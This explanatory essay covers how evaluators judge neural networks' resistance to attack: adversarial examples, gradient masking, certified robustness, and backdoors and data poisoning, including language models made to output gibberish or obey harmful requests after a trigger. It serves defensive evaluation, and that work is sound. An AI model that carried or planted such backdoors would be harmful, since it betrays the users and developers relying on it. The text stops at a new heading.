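# Judging a neural network's resistance to attack when its neurons are hard to interpret

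## Neurons, attacks and what an evaluator has to judge

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by putting numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers decide how the layers fit together, but a training procedure sets the constants in the arithmetic, of which there can be billions. It adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs for a large collection of examples come close to the desired ones. Neural networks recognise faces and road signs, screen email for fraud and write the replies of chatbots. Somebody may gain from making a network fail at any of these jobs, so an evaluator may have to say, before the network is used, how it would behave under attack.

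An evaluator can judge ordinary software's resistance to attack partly by reading its code. A trained neural network has little to read except its parameters, and people disagree about how much anyone can learn from them.

### From one neuron to a language model

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and another constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation.

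Suppose a neuron has three inputs, the brightness of three pixels, with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, and its bias is −0.1. The total is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5

A common nonlinear function keeps positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so here the activation is 0.5. Darkening the third pixel to 0 lowers the total to −0.1, so the activation becomes 0. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

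A layer consists of many neurons that share the same inputs but have different weights. It computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table with one row of weights per neuron, and b is the list of biases. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an image network, the first layer works on pixels, so a person can at least see what each weight multiplies. A few layers up, each weight only determines how much one neuron's activation contributes to another's, and what either activation represents depends on all the weights below. An evaluator who has the weights can recompute every activation exactly without knowing what it represents.

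The evaluator would like to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "red octagon" or "this text is in French". Anthropic (2025) describes features as interpretable building blocks of a model's computation, whereas neurons are the units that do the computing. A feature may correspond to one neuron or to a pattern across many, and some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

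Language models use the same kind of neuron inside a more elaborate structure. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer adds to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the list for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), sit between the attention layers. They contain the neurons and work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

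The neurons in recent language models are slightly more complicated than the three-pixel one. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose neurons each compute two weighted sums, put one of them through a smooth nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other. The activation is still a single number, though it can now be negative. The neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The text therefore changes only the size and sign of what the neuron adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool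 John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron might think they were unrelated, even though the neuron promotes the same name each time.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an input whose classification an attacker can change to any class they like, often with a minimal alteration.

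The three-pixel neuron shows why small changes can be enough. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1, raising the second by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 reduces the total from 0.5 to −0.1, which switches the neuron off. Each pixel changed only slightly, but because of the weights, every change lowered the total. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate the most damaging directions for the whole network at once. Without the weights, an attacker can still send trial inputs and watch the outputs, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

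Real attackers often alter inputs without using mathematical optimisation. The NIST taxonomy describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. An evaluator who tests only tiny, optimised changes would miss such attacks.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the network learns something wrong. The crudest version lowers the network's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing detects. An attack that damages only the recognition of stop signs is harder to detect because stop signs make up a small part of the test set.

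A backdoor is harder still. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews how attackers can compromise a network at stages from planning to operation. In its example, an attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training set of a road-sign classifier. The pictures show stop signs with a yellow post-it note on them, labelled as speed limit 100. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs and real speed-limit signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow post-it as speed limit 100. The post-it is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is the backdoor. In a face-recognition system, the trigger could be a particular pair of sunglasses.

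Berghoff and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets hold of a finished network can insert a backdoor by retraining it on specially made examples, without touching the original training set. Developers also commonly start from networks and data sets from other companies. A clean training set at the developer's end therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Evasion attacks and backdoors can look identical to an evaluator. Researchers have also fooled sign classifiers with black and white stickers without tampering with training. They searched for a pattern that exploited a weakness training had left by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and makes the network respond to it. An evaluator who sees a network misclassify a stickered sign does not yet know whether anybody planted the fault.

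This is one reason to keep robustness apart from resilience to corrupted training. Robustness concerns how a given network behaves when somebody alters its inputs. Resilience here concerns whether training produces a sound network even when somebody has tampered with the data or the process. A network can have either property without the other. The post-it network might withstand every small change to its pixels and still contain the backdoor, and a network trained on clean data can still fail on an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues list robustness and resilience as separate attributes, but others use the terms more loosely. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness by disturbances to the inputs and then counts poisoning among the things that damage it. An evaluator who reads that a network "is robust" should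 ask which kind of attack the writer meant.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from behaviour

Berghoff and colleagues argue that networks are hard to evaluate because their internal representations are hard to interpret. A sufficiently knowledgeable programmer can read a conventional program and follow what it does. The same programmer can understand a network's task and general approach, but cannot translate its internal representation into terms that explain how it operates. They conclude that inspecting a network will not reveal attacks on it, which show "essentially only" in its incorrect behaviour, and that even this behaviour may be hard to notice.

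This is a serious gap for backdoors. If the sign classifier were conventional software, it would contain an instruction to check for a yellow square and return "speed limit 100". A reviewer could find that instruction without seeing a sign with a post-it on it. In the network, the same rule exists only as particular values among millions of unlabeled weights, so the reviewer has to rely on test photographs. Since natural photographs almost never contain the trigger, the backdoored network scores as well on them as a clean one would.

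The comparison makes software look slightly easier to review than it is. Reviewers also miss deliberately hidden flaws in code, and large programs contain parts that no one fully understands. But code reviewers have a procedure that can expose such a flaw before anyone triggers it. According to the 2020 BSI paper, complex networks had no equivalent, and the remedies it proposes rely heavily on documenting and protecting the training process.

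Even with more testing, an evaluator could not cover every possible input. Berghoff and colleagues counted the possible inputs for some well-known networks. LeNet-5, an early classifier of handwritten digits, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel. Each image has 6,272 bits, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images.

| Network | Input | Possible inputs | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
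| LeNet-5 | small grey images | 2⁶²⁷² | about 60,000 |
| VGG-16 | colour photographs | 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ | about 135 million |
| ResNet-152 | colour photographs | 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ | about 60 million |
| BERT | text of up to 512 tokens | at most 2⁷⁶⁸⁰ | about 345 million |

The number 2⁶²⁷² has 1,889 digits. A test set of a billion images would cover about 2³⁰ of these possible inputs. These networks are also old and small. A language model that accepts 100,000 tokens has up to 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, using the BSI figure of 15 bits per token for BERT.

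Most of these inputs are meaningless static that no camera or writer would produce, and natural data fills only a small part of the space. This makes accidental failures somewhat less worrying, but attackers can deliberately compute inputs outside that part.

A conventional program that accepts the same small images also has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs, but that number doesn't stop a reviewer from judging it, because a single line of code can settle what happens for an enormous block of inputs. If the program never uses the corner pixels, for example, changing them can't affect the result, and nobody needs to test those changes. Without statements of that kind about a network, the evaluator can only test a sample of inputs, which is always a tiny fraction of the total. Berghoff and colleagues therefore say that a test set provides only heuristic guarantees. It gives a reasonable indication of how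 the network will do on similar data, but no formal assurance that the network is correct or robust.

Later language models have also proved hard to interpret. In late 2025 the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic still introduced its work, on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. The German agency BSI remains cautious about methods that explain a network's outputs after the fact. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) warns that these methods have limitations that make their reliable use in assessments questionable.

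### One paper from 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined both the difficulty of interpreting neural networks and their vulnerability to tiny changes in input. At the time, researchers interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of neurons, collecting the images that gave the highest randomly weighted sum of a layer's activations. These images seemed to share a theme as often as the images for single neurons did. If a random mixture looks as meaningful as a neuron, the neuron isn't special, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the meaning lies in the space of a layer's activations as a whole.

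For the other half, they took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could barely read them. A test with random disturbances would therefore hardly ever produce the calculated changes that made the network fail. Other networks trained on different data also misclassified some of the altered images.

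Of the two findings, the claim about neurons has held up less well. It rested on people looking at rows of pictures, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and later measurements went against it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work in which the directions of single neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a computation as the learned features built to replace them. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons,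 even in very large models.

The finding about small changes has held up much better. Spammers had been evading simpler classifiers since at least 2004, and more than a decade of work on deep networks has not removed the weakness. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that designing models which resist evasion and keep their accuracy "remains an open problem". Progress in interpreting neurons does not by itself solve it. A person might understand every neuron in a classifier and still find it just as easy to fool, although they would have a better chance of explaining how it is fooled.

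### What the evaluator has to answer

An evaluator receives a trained network, sometimes with its training data and sometimes with nothing but the weights, and has three questions to answer:

- Which inputs break it?
- Did anybody plant something in it?
- How far do the answers extend beyond the inputs that the evaluator actually tried?

One adversarial example proves that a network can fail, but ten thousand unsuccessful attempts do not prove that it is resistant, because a cleverer attacker may succeed with one more. The evaluator is at an even greater disadvantage when searching for a backdoor. The attacker had to choose only one trigger, while the evaluator does not know what it looks like, which output it forces, or whether it exists.

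The main question is therefore how far the results extend beyond the inputs tested. A test on ten thousand photographs of ordinary road signs would find nothing wrong with the post-it network, and every result would be correct. To draw conclusions about other photographs, the evaluator needs more evidence, such as a mathematical proof that covers a whole range of inputs, or an account of what the neurons compute that is good enough to predict how the network will respond to a yellow square.

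## What tests and proofs show without looking inside the network

An evaluator can learn a lot about how a network behaves under attack without knowing what its neurons represent. They can attack the network and count the failures, or prove that no change to an input within some limit can alter the output. Both methods may use the weights, but only for calculation, so nobody needs to interpret them.

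### Attacking an image classifier

The evaluator first decides what the attacker knows and may change. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) make the usual assumption of a white-box attacker, who has the weights and knows about any defence but cannot interfere with training. Evaluators mostly test against white-box attackers because a network that withstands them should also withstand black-box attackers, who lack the weights.

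The limit on changes consists of a number, ε, and a way of measuring distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker make bigger changes to a few pixels and leave the rest alone.

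Limits on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance are easy to confuse. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A network that withstands every change up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 may therefore still fail under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to that amount.

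The next step is to search for the most damaging change within the limit. The standard method is the projected-gradient attack, which repeats one small step:

δₜ₊₁ = Π_ε( δₜ + α · sign ∇_δ L(f(x + δₜ), y) )

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and δₜ is the change after t steps. The loss L measures how far the network's output f(x + δₜ) is from the correct label. The gradient ∇_δ L shows how the loss changes when each colour value increases slightly, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The attack moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π_ε then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit ε.

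One step is enough for the three-pixel neuron because the gradient of its total is its list of weights. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time. Jung and Szyller used 20 steps in a version of the attack that reverses the sign to move towards a chosen label.

One attack with one step size can easily miss a weakness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of them black-box. According to the paper *RobustBench*, almost all defences were weaker against AutoAttack than their original publications had reported.

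The evaluator then reports robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Out of 10,000 images, that is 9,360 before the attack and 7,528 after it. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the network gets wrong under it. Here that is 1,832 out of 9,360, or 19.6%.

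Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide weak cases that an attacker who can choose the image could exploit. Jung and Szyller looked for the weakest cases. They took training images close to the border between two classes and replaced each label with the class that another network had ranked second. They then trained a classifier on the altered set with adversarial training, a defence that generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. They then searched for small changes that would bring back the original label.

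With 1% of the training images relabelled, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images, while the search succeeded on 91.10% of the relabelled images whose new labels the network had learned. These images were selected for fragility, and the original label was the natural one, so the 91% figure does not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed. But a single robust-accuracy figure would not have revealed this weak group.

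### Why a failed attack proves so little

Suppose an attack fools the network by changing an image by a distance of 0.03. The smallest change that fools it is then at most 0.03, and might be only 0.01 if the attack was weak. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks give an upper bound on the change a network can withstand, while security requires a lower bound.

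If the attack finds nothing, the evaluator has no upper bound on the smallest change that would fool the network on that image, and counts the image as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as true robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower it.

Attacks may not come close to the best possible one, because some networks defeat the search without being robust. Goodfellow calls this gradient masking. The defence makes the gradient useless to the attack algorithm, for instance by making it tiny, noisy or wrong in direction. The damaging change still exists, but the gradient no longer guides the attack towards it. Developers can cause this by accident and may sincerely believe their network is robust.

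An evaluator can look for results that make no sense if the gradients are working:

- A black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack with the same limit fails, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Random changes fool the network on images where the gradient attack found nothing.
- Robust accuracy stays high when ε is so large that the attacker could paint the whole image grey.
- An attack with one big step does better than one with many small steps.

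In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke several published defences with this weakness. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that several defences of this kind fall to 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's resistance. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that became very resistant to gradient attacks after the researchers put a small trainable network in front of them. Black-box attacks can still work against gradient masking, but the researchers easily defeated those by combining several masked networks and choosing among them at random. The paper also cites earlier models that AutoAttack had overrated and that lost almost all their accuracy under adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

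*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls designing an adaptive attack an "often non-obvious and time consuming task", and proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking directly. Because adaptive attacks are hard to design, RobustBench accepts adaptive results alongside its standard ones. AutoAttack is a good first test, but an evaluation report that gives only its score is incomplete.

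### The CLEVER score

In 2018, researchers presented CLEVER, a score meant to estimate, without running attacks, how far an image is from the nearest change that fools the network. The method samples many random points near the image, measures how steeply the network's scores change at each, and uses the steepest slopes to estimate the maximum slope nearby. If the winning class leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance, the nearest change that fools the network is at least 0.2 away.

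The calculation is valid only if 10 really is the maximum slope. Goodfellow showed how masking breaks it. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding every colour value to one of 255 levels. This hardly alters the images, so the network remains about as easy to fool as before. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random sample almost never lands on a jump. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps satisfies the method's mathematical conditions, but the random samples still miss the ramps.

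*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the score against part of this criticism. CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and its random samples will probably fall outside a small masked region around the image. The paper accepts that layers such as the staircase remain a concern. Goodfellow's more general objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", still stands. A user who gets a high score cannot tell from it whether the network is robust or the sampling failed.

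### Proving that no change works

The calculation behind CLEVER becomes a proof if somebody knows the maximum slope instead of estimating it. Mathematicians call a guaranteed maximum a Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for ℓ2 distance:

radius = (score of the winning class − next highest score) / (L × √2)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores. No change smaller than the radius can alter the classification, whatever method the attacker uses, a guarantee called certified robustness.

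Any network of standard layers without attention has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for L. In an ordinary network that limit is usually so large that the guaranteed radius, within which no change to the input can alter the answer, is close to zero. Researchers therefore restrict the layers during training so that none can increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps L at 1 or less. A large lead for the winning class is not evidence of robustness unless we also know how quickly that lead can shrink. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. In the ordinary network, the winning class leads by 10.2 points but loses that lead within a distance of about 0.07. The restricted network has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34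 if L is 1.

Exact verification is another method. In a network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. Verifiers can rule out many of them at once, although Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case. Practical verifiers use faster approximations, which sometimes fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

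Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever is inside it. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Moving the original image a little only moves the cloud of noisy copies a little, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change completely. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

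where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

If σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", the runner-up can have at most 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Nobody can measure the 90% exactly, because that would take infinitely many copies. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 copies "stop sign", the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If it labels all of 100,000 copies that way, the radius rises only to about 1.9. A large guaranteed radius therefore takes a lot of computing, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also applies only to the vote over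 noisy copies, so an operator who deploys the original classifier without the voting doesn't get it.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust to perturbations of size up to ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because robust images that the method cannot certify count as failures.

Even when the proof is correct, the software that implements it can have errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, at a distance within which adversarial examples were plentiful. Some certifiers also estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If they stop early, L is too small and the radius too large, much as with CLEVER. An evaluator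 should therefore ask which program produced a certificate.

### How far apart the two kinds of figures are

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for this reason, and notes that the AutoAttack accuracy can never be lower than the certified accuracy.

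Published figures on standard benchmarks mostly come from different networks, each trained with one kind of test in mind. Bunzel collected the AutoAttack results for RobustBench models published up to 2024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives certified results for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives certified results under smoothing noise. ImageNet is a much harder benchmark than CIFAR-10, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

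| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Evidence | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | attacks, best of 98 networks | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | attacks, mean of 20 networks | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.42 (108/255) | proof, Lipschitz | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.75 | proof, smoothing | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | attacks, mean of 30 networks | 46.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | proof, Lipschitz | 22.4% |
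| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.5 | proof, smoothing | 32.7% |

The fairest comparison is on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 distance. The attack-tested networks average 76.4% at a limit of 0.5, while the certified network of Hu and colleagues reaches 55.8% at 0.42. The certified network is about 20 points lower even though its limit is easier and it is being compared with an average instead of the best attack-tested network. Some of the gap may be real weakness in the certified network, and some may come from images that are robust but that the proof can't certify. Attacking the certified network would help show how much each contributes.

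On ImageNet, the attack tests and the proofs measure distance differently, so subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful. A rough conversion shows how small the certified changes are. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas the attack tests allowed four steps. Hu and colleagues' network also classifies only 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly at this setting, against 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Smoothing does better on both counts, with up to 72.3% on unaltered photographs, but it has to run the network many times for every picture.

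More training slowly improves both attack-tested and certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that a leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million computer-generated training images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Its developers extrapolated that getting near the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they had used. Another group found that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points to certified accuracy.

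### Poisoned training data

In the cases so far, the evaluator has had a starting image and a limit on how far to search. An evaluator looking for a backdoor has neither, because the attacker doesn't have to keep the trigger small.

Blind testing has almost no chance of finding even a short trigger. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³ possible three-token triggers, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. A million random tests would have one chance in 125 million of including the right one. Even these figures assume that the evaluator would recognise the bad behaviour and that the trigger works in any sentence the evaluator puts it in.

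Optimisation methods such as trigger inversion depend on nearly correct triggers producing slightly suspicious answers, which the evaluator can use to guide the search. An attacker can train a backdoor to give few of these hints. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given a string that looked similar to the trigger.

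Souly and colleagues mainly studied how much data an attacker has to corrupt. Earlier work had expressed this as a percentage, which made large models look safer, since even 0.1% of an enormous training set is a lot of text. The team trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

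The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave no protection. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

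Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch language, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Still, knowing that 99.99% of a training set is clean should not reassure an evaluator, because the attack needed less than 0.00017% of the largest model's training set.

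Adding clean training data can make an attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. When the test images had no patch, it was at most 0.3%.

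The extra clean images matter because they show the digits 0 to 4 without the patch and with labels other than 7. In the poisoned examples, the patch always appears on one of these digits, so the network can learn to link the label 7 to the digit, the patch or a combination. With the clean images added, only the patch predicts the label 7 for these digits. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the size of the training set does not explain the effect.

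The same thing happened in language models, with poison that a human reader would be unlikely to spot. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everybody else in English. A copy trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German, even after the same number of training steps.

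Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how strongly the trained model should show the behaviour when the trigger is present:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and adds nothing.

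The formula does not cover everything the researchers observed. One of their models learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. The language experiments used two fairly small models and purpose-built poison, so nobody knows yet how common the effect is in practice. Other studies have found that clean data weakens a poison or leaves it unchanged, so an evaluator can't predict how clean data will affect a given poison. Training a test model on a suspicious batch and finding nothing wrong doesn't clear the batch, since the backdoor may appear only after somebody mixes the batch with the rest of the training data.

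### A guarantee from voting

A kind of proof also exists for poisoning, but the developer has to prepare for it before training. The developer splits the training set into separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example by its own content, and trains a separate network on each part. The finished system returns the answer that gets the most votes from these networks. One poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can corrupt only one network and change only one vote.

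Suppose there are 100 networks and a photograph gets 61 votes for "stop sign", 30 for "speed limit" and 9 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for "stop sign" into one for "speed limit", which shortens the lead by two. After 15 such changes, "stop sign" still wins by 46 to 45. After 16, "speed limit" wins by 46 to 45. The system therefore guarantees that adding or removing any 15 training examples could not have changed this answer, and the guarantee holds without anyone knowing what the poisoned examples look like or whether there are any.

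The guarantee also covers a photograph of a stop sign with a post-it on it, provided that the winning margin in the vote on that photograph is wide enough. An evaluator who never thinks of post-its won't see that vote in advance. But the system counts the votes again for every image it receives, so an operator can at least treat narrow results with suspicion.

Each network learns from only a hundredth of the data, and usually becomes less accurate as a result. The method is impractical for large language models. Ruling out an effect from 250 poisoned documents would require the winning answer to lead by at least 501 votes, and so would require at least 501 separate models. If the developer divided the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model among them, each would get about 520 million, whereas the smallest model in that study had at least 6 billion. The guarantee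 also no longer holds if somebody edits the weights after training, so the evaluator would still need to know what had happened to the weights since then.

### Whether interpretation is still needed

For a small image classifier and an attacker who makes small changes to pixels, there is a good argument that interpretation is a distraction. A certificate holds even if everybody has misunderstood every neuron. An interpretation can be wrong and still sound convincing, and in 2018 stronger attacks exposed the bad defences. It is hard to see what an explanation of the neurons would add to a valid proof that covers all the changes in question.

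The argument gets weaker as networks grow. The verification experiments in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used a seven-layer network. Hu and colleagues have since certified networks with up to two billion parameters, but they had to leave out attention because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose certificates are as large as those of convolutional image networks. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits to the input. Similar guarantees are a long way off for chatbots, which read long texts and can respond to each in many acceptable ways.

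Most certificates also don't cover the attacks that worry people outside the laboratory. A 4-by-4-pixel post-it that changes each colour value it covers by half the scale moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, more than eight times the limit in Hu and colleagues' best-known comparison with other methods. Cropping and blurring, which real phishing pages have used, also fall outside what most certificates cover. Goodfellow and Papernot explained early on, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, that researchers prove things about small regions around known images because they can agree that everything in such a region deserves the same label. Nobody can list all the other images a system will meet, or describe exactly which changes should not affect the label.

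A certificate can also be valid for a wrong answer, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. In the backdoored sign classifier, a stop sign with a yellow post-it could be certified as "speed limit 100" with a large radius. The proof would then guarantee that the classifier keeps giving this wrong answer under any change to the pixels within that radius.

Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single defence was enough, because adaptive attackers could get around every one published by then, and recommended combining several. Tests and proofs belong in that combination, and an evaluator should prefer a proof that covers the attack in question to any interpretation of the neurons. For an unknown trigger in a finished network, though, tests and proofs leave the evaluator with 10¹⁴ candidates and no starting point. Interpretation would help there if it could narrow the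 list to a few candidates worth testing.

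## Working out what individual neurons respond to

Suppose the evaluator of the sign classifier knew that one neuron responded to small yellow squares and pushed the output towards "speed limit 100". The evaluator could then test a single photograph of a stop sign with a yellow post-it on it, instead of searching blindly for an attack. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, explain why neurons might be readable in this way. Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before, so a single neuron might represent something meaningful to the layers after it.

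### Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most

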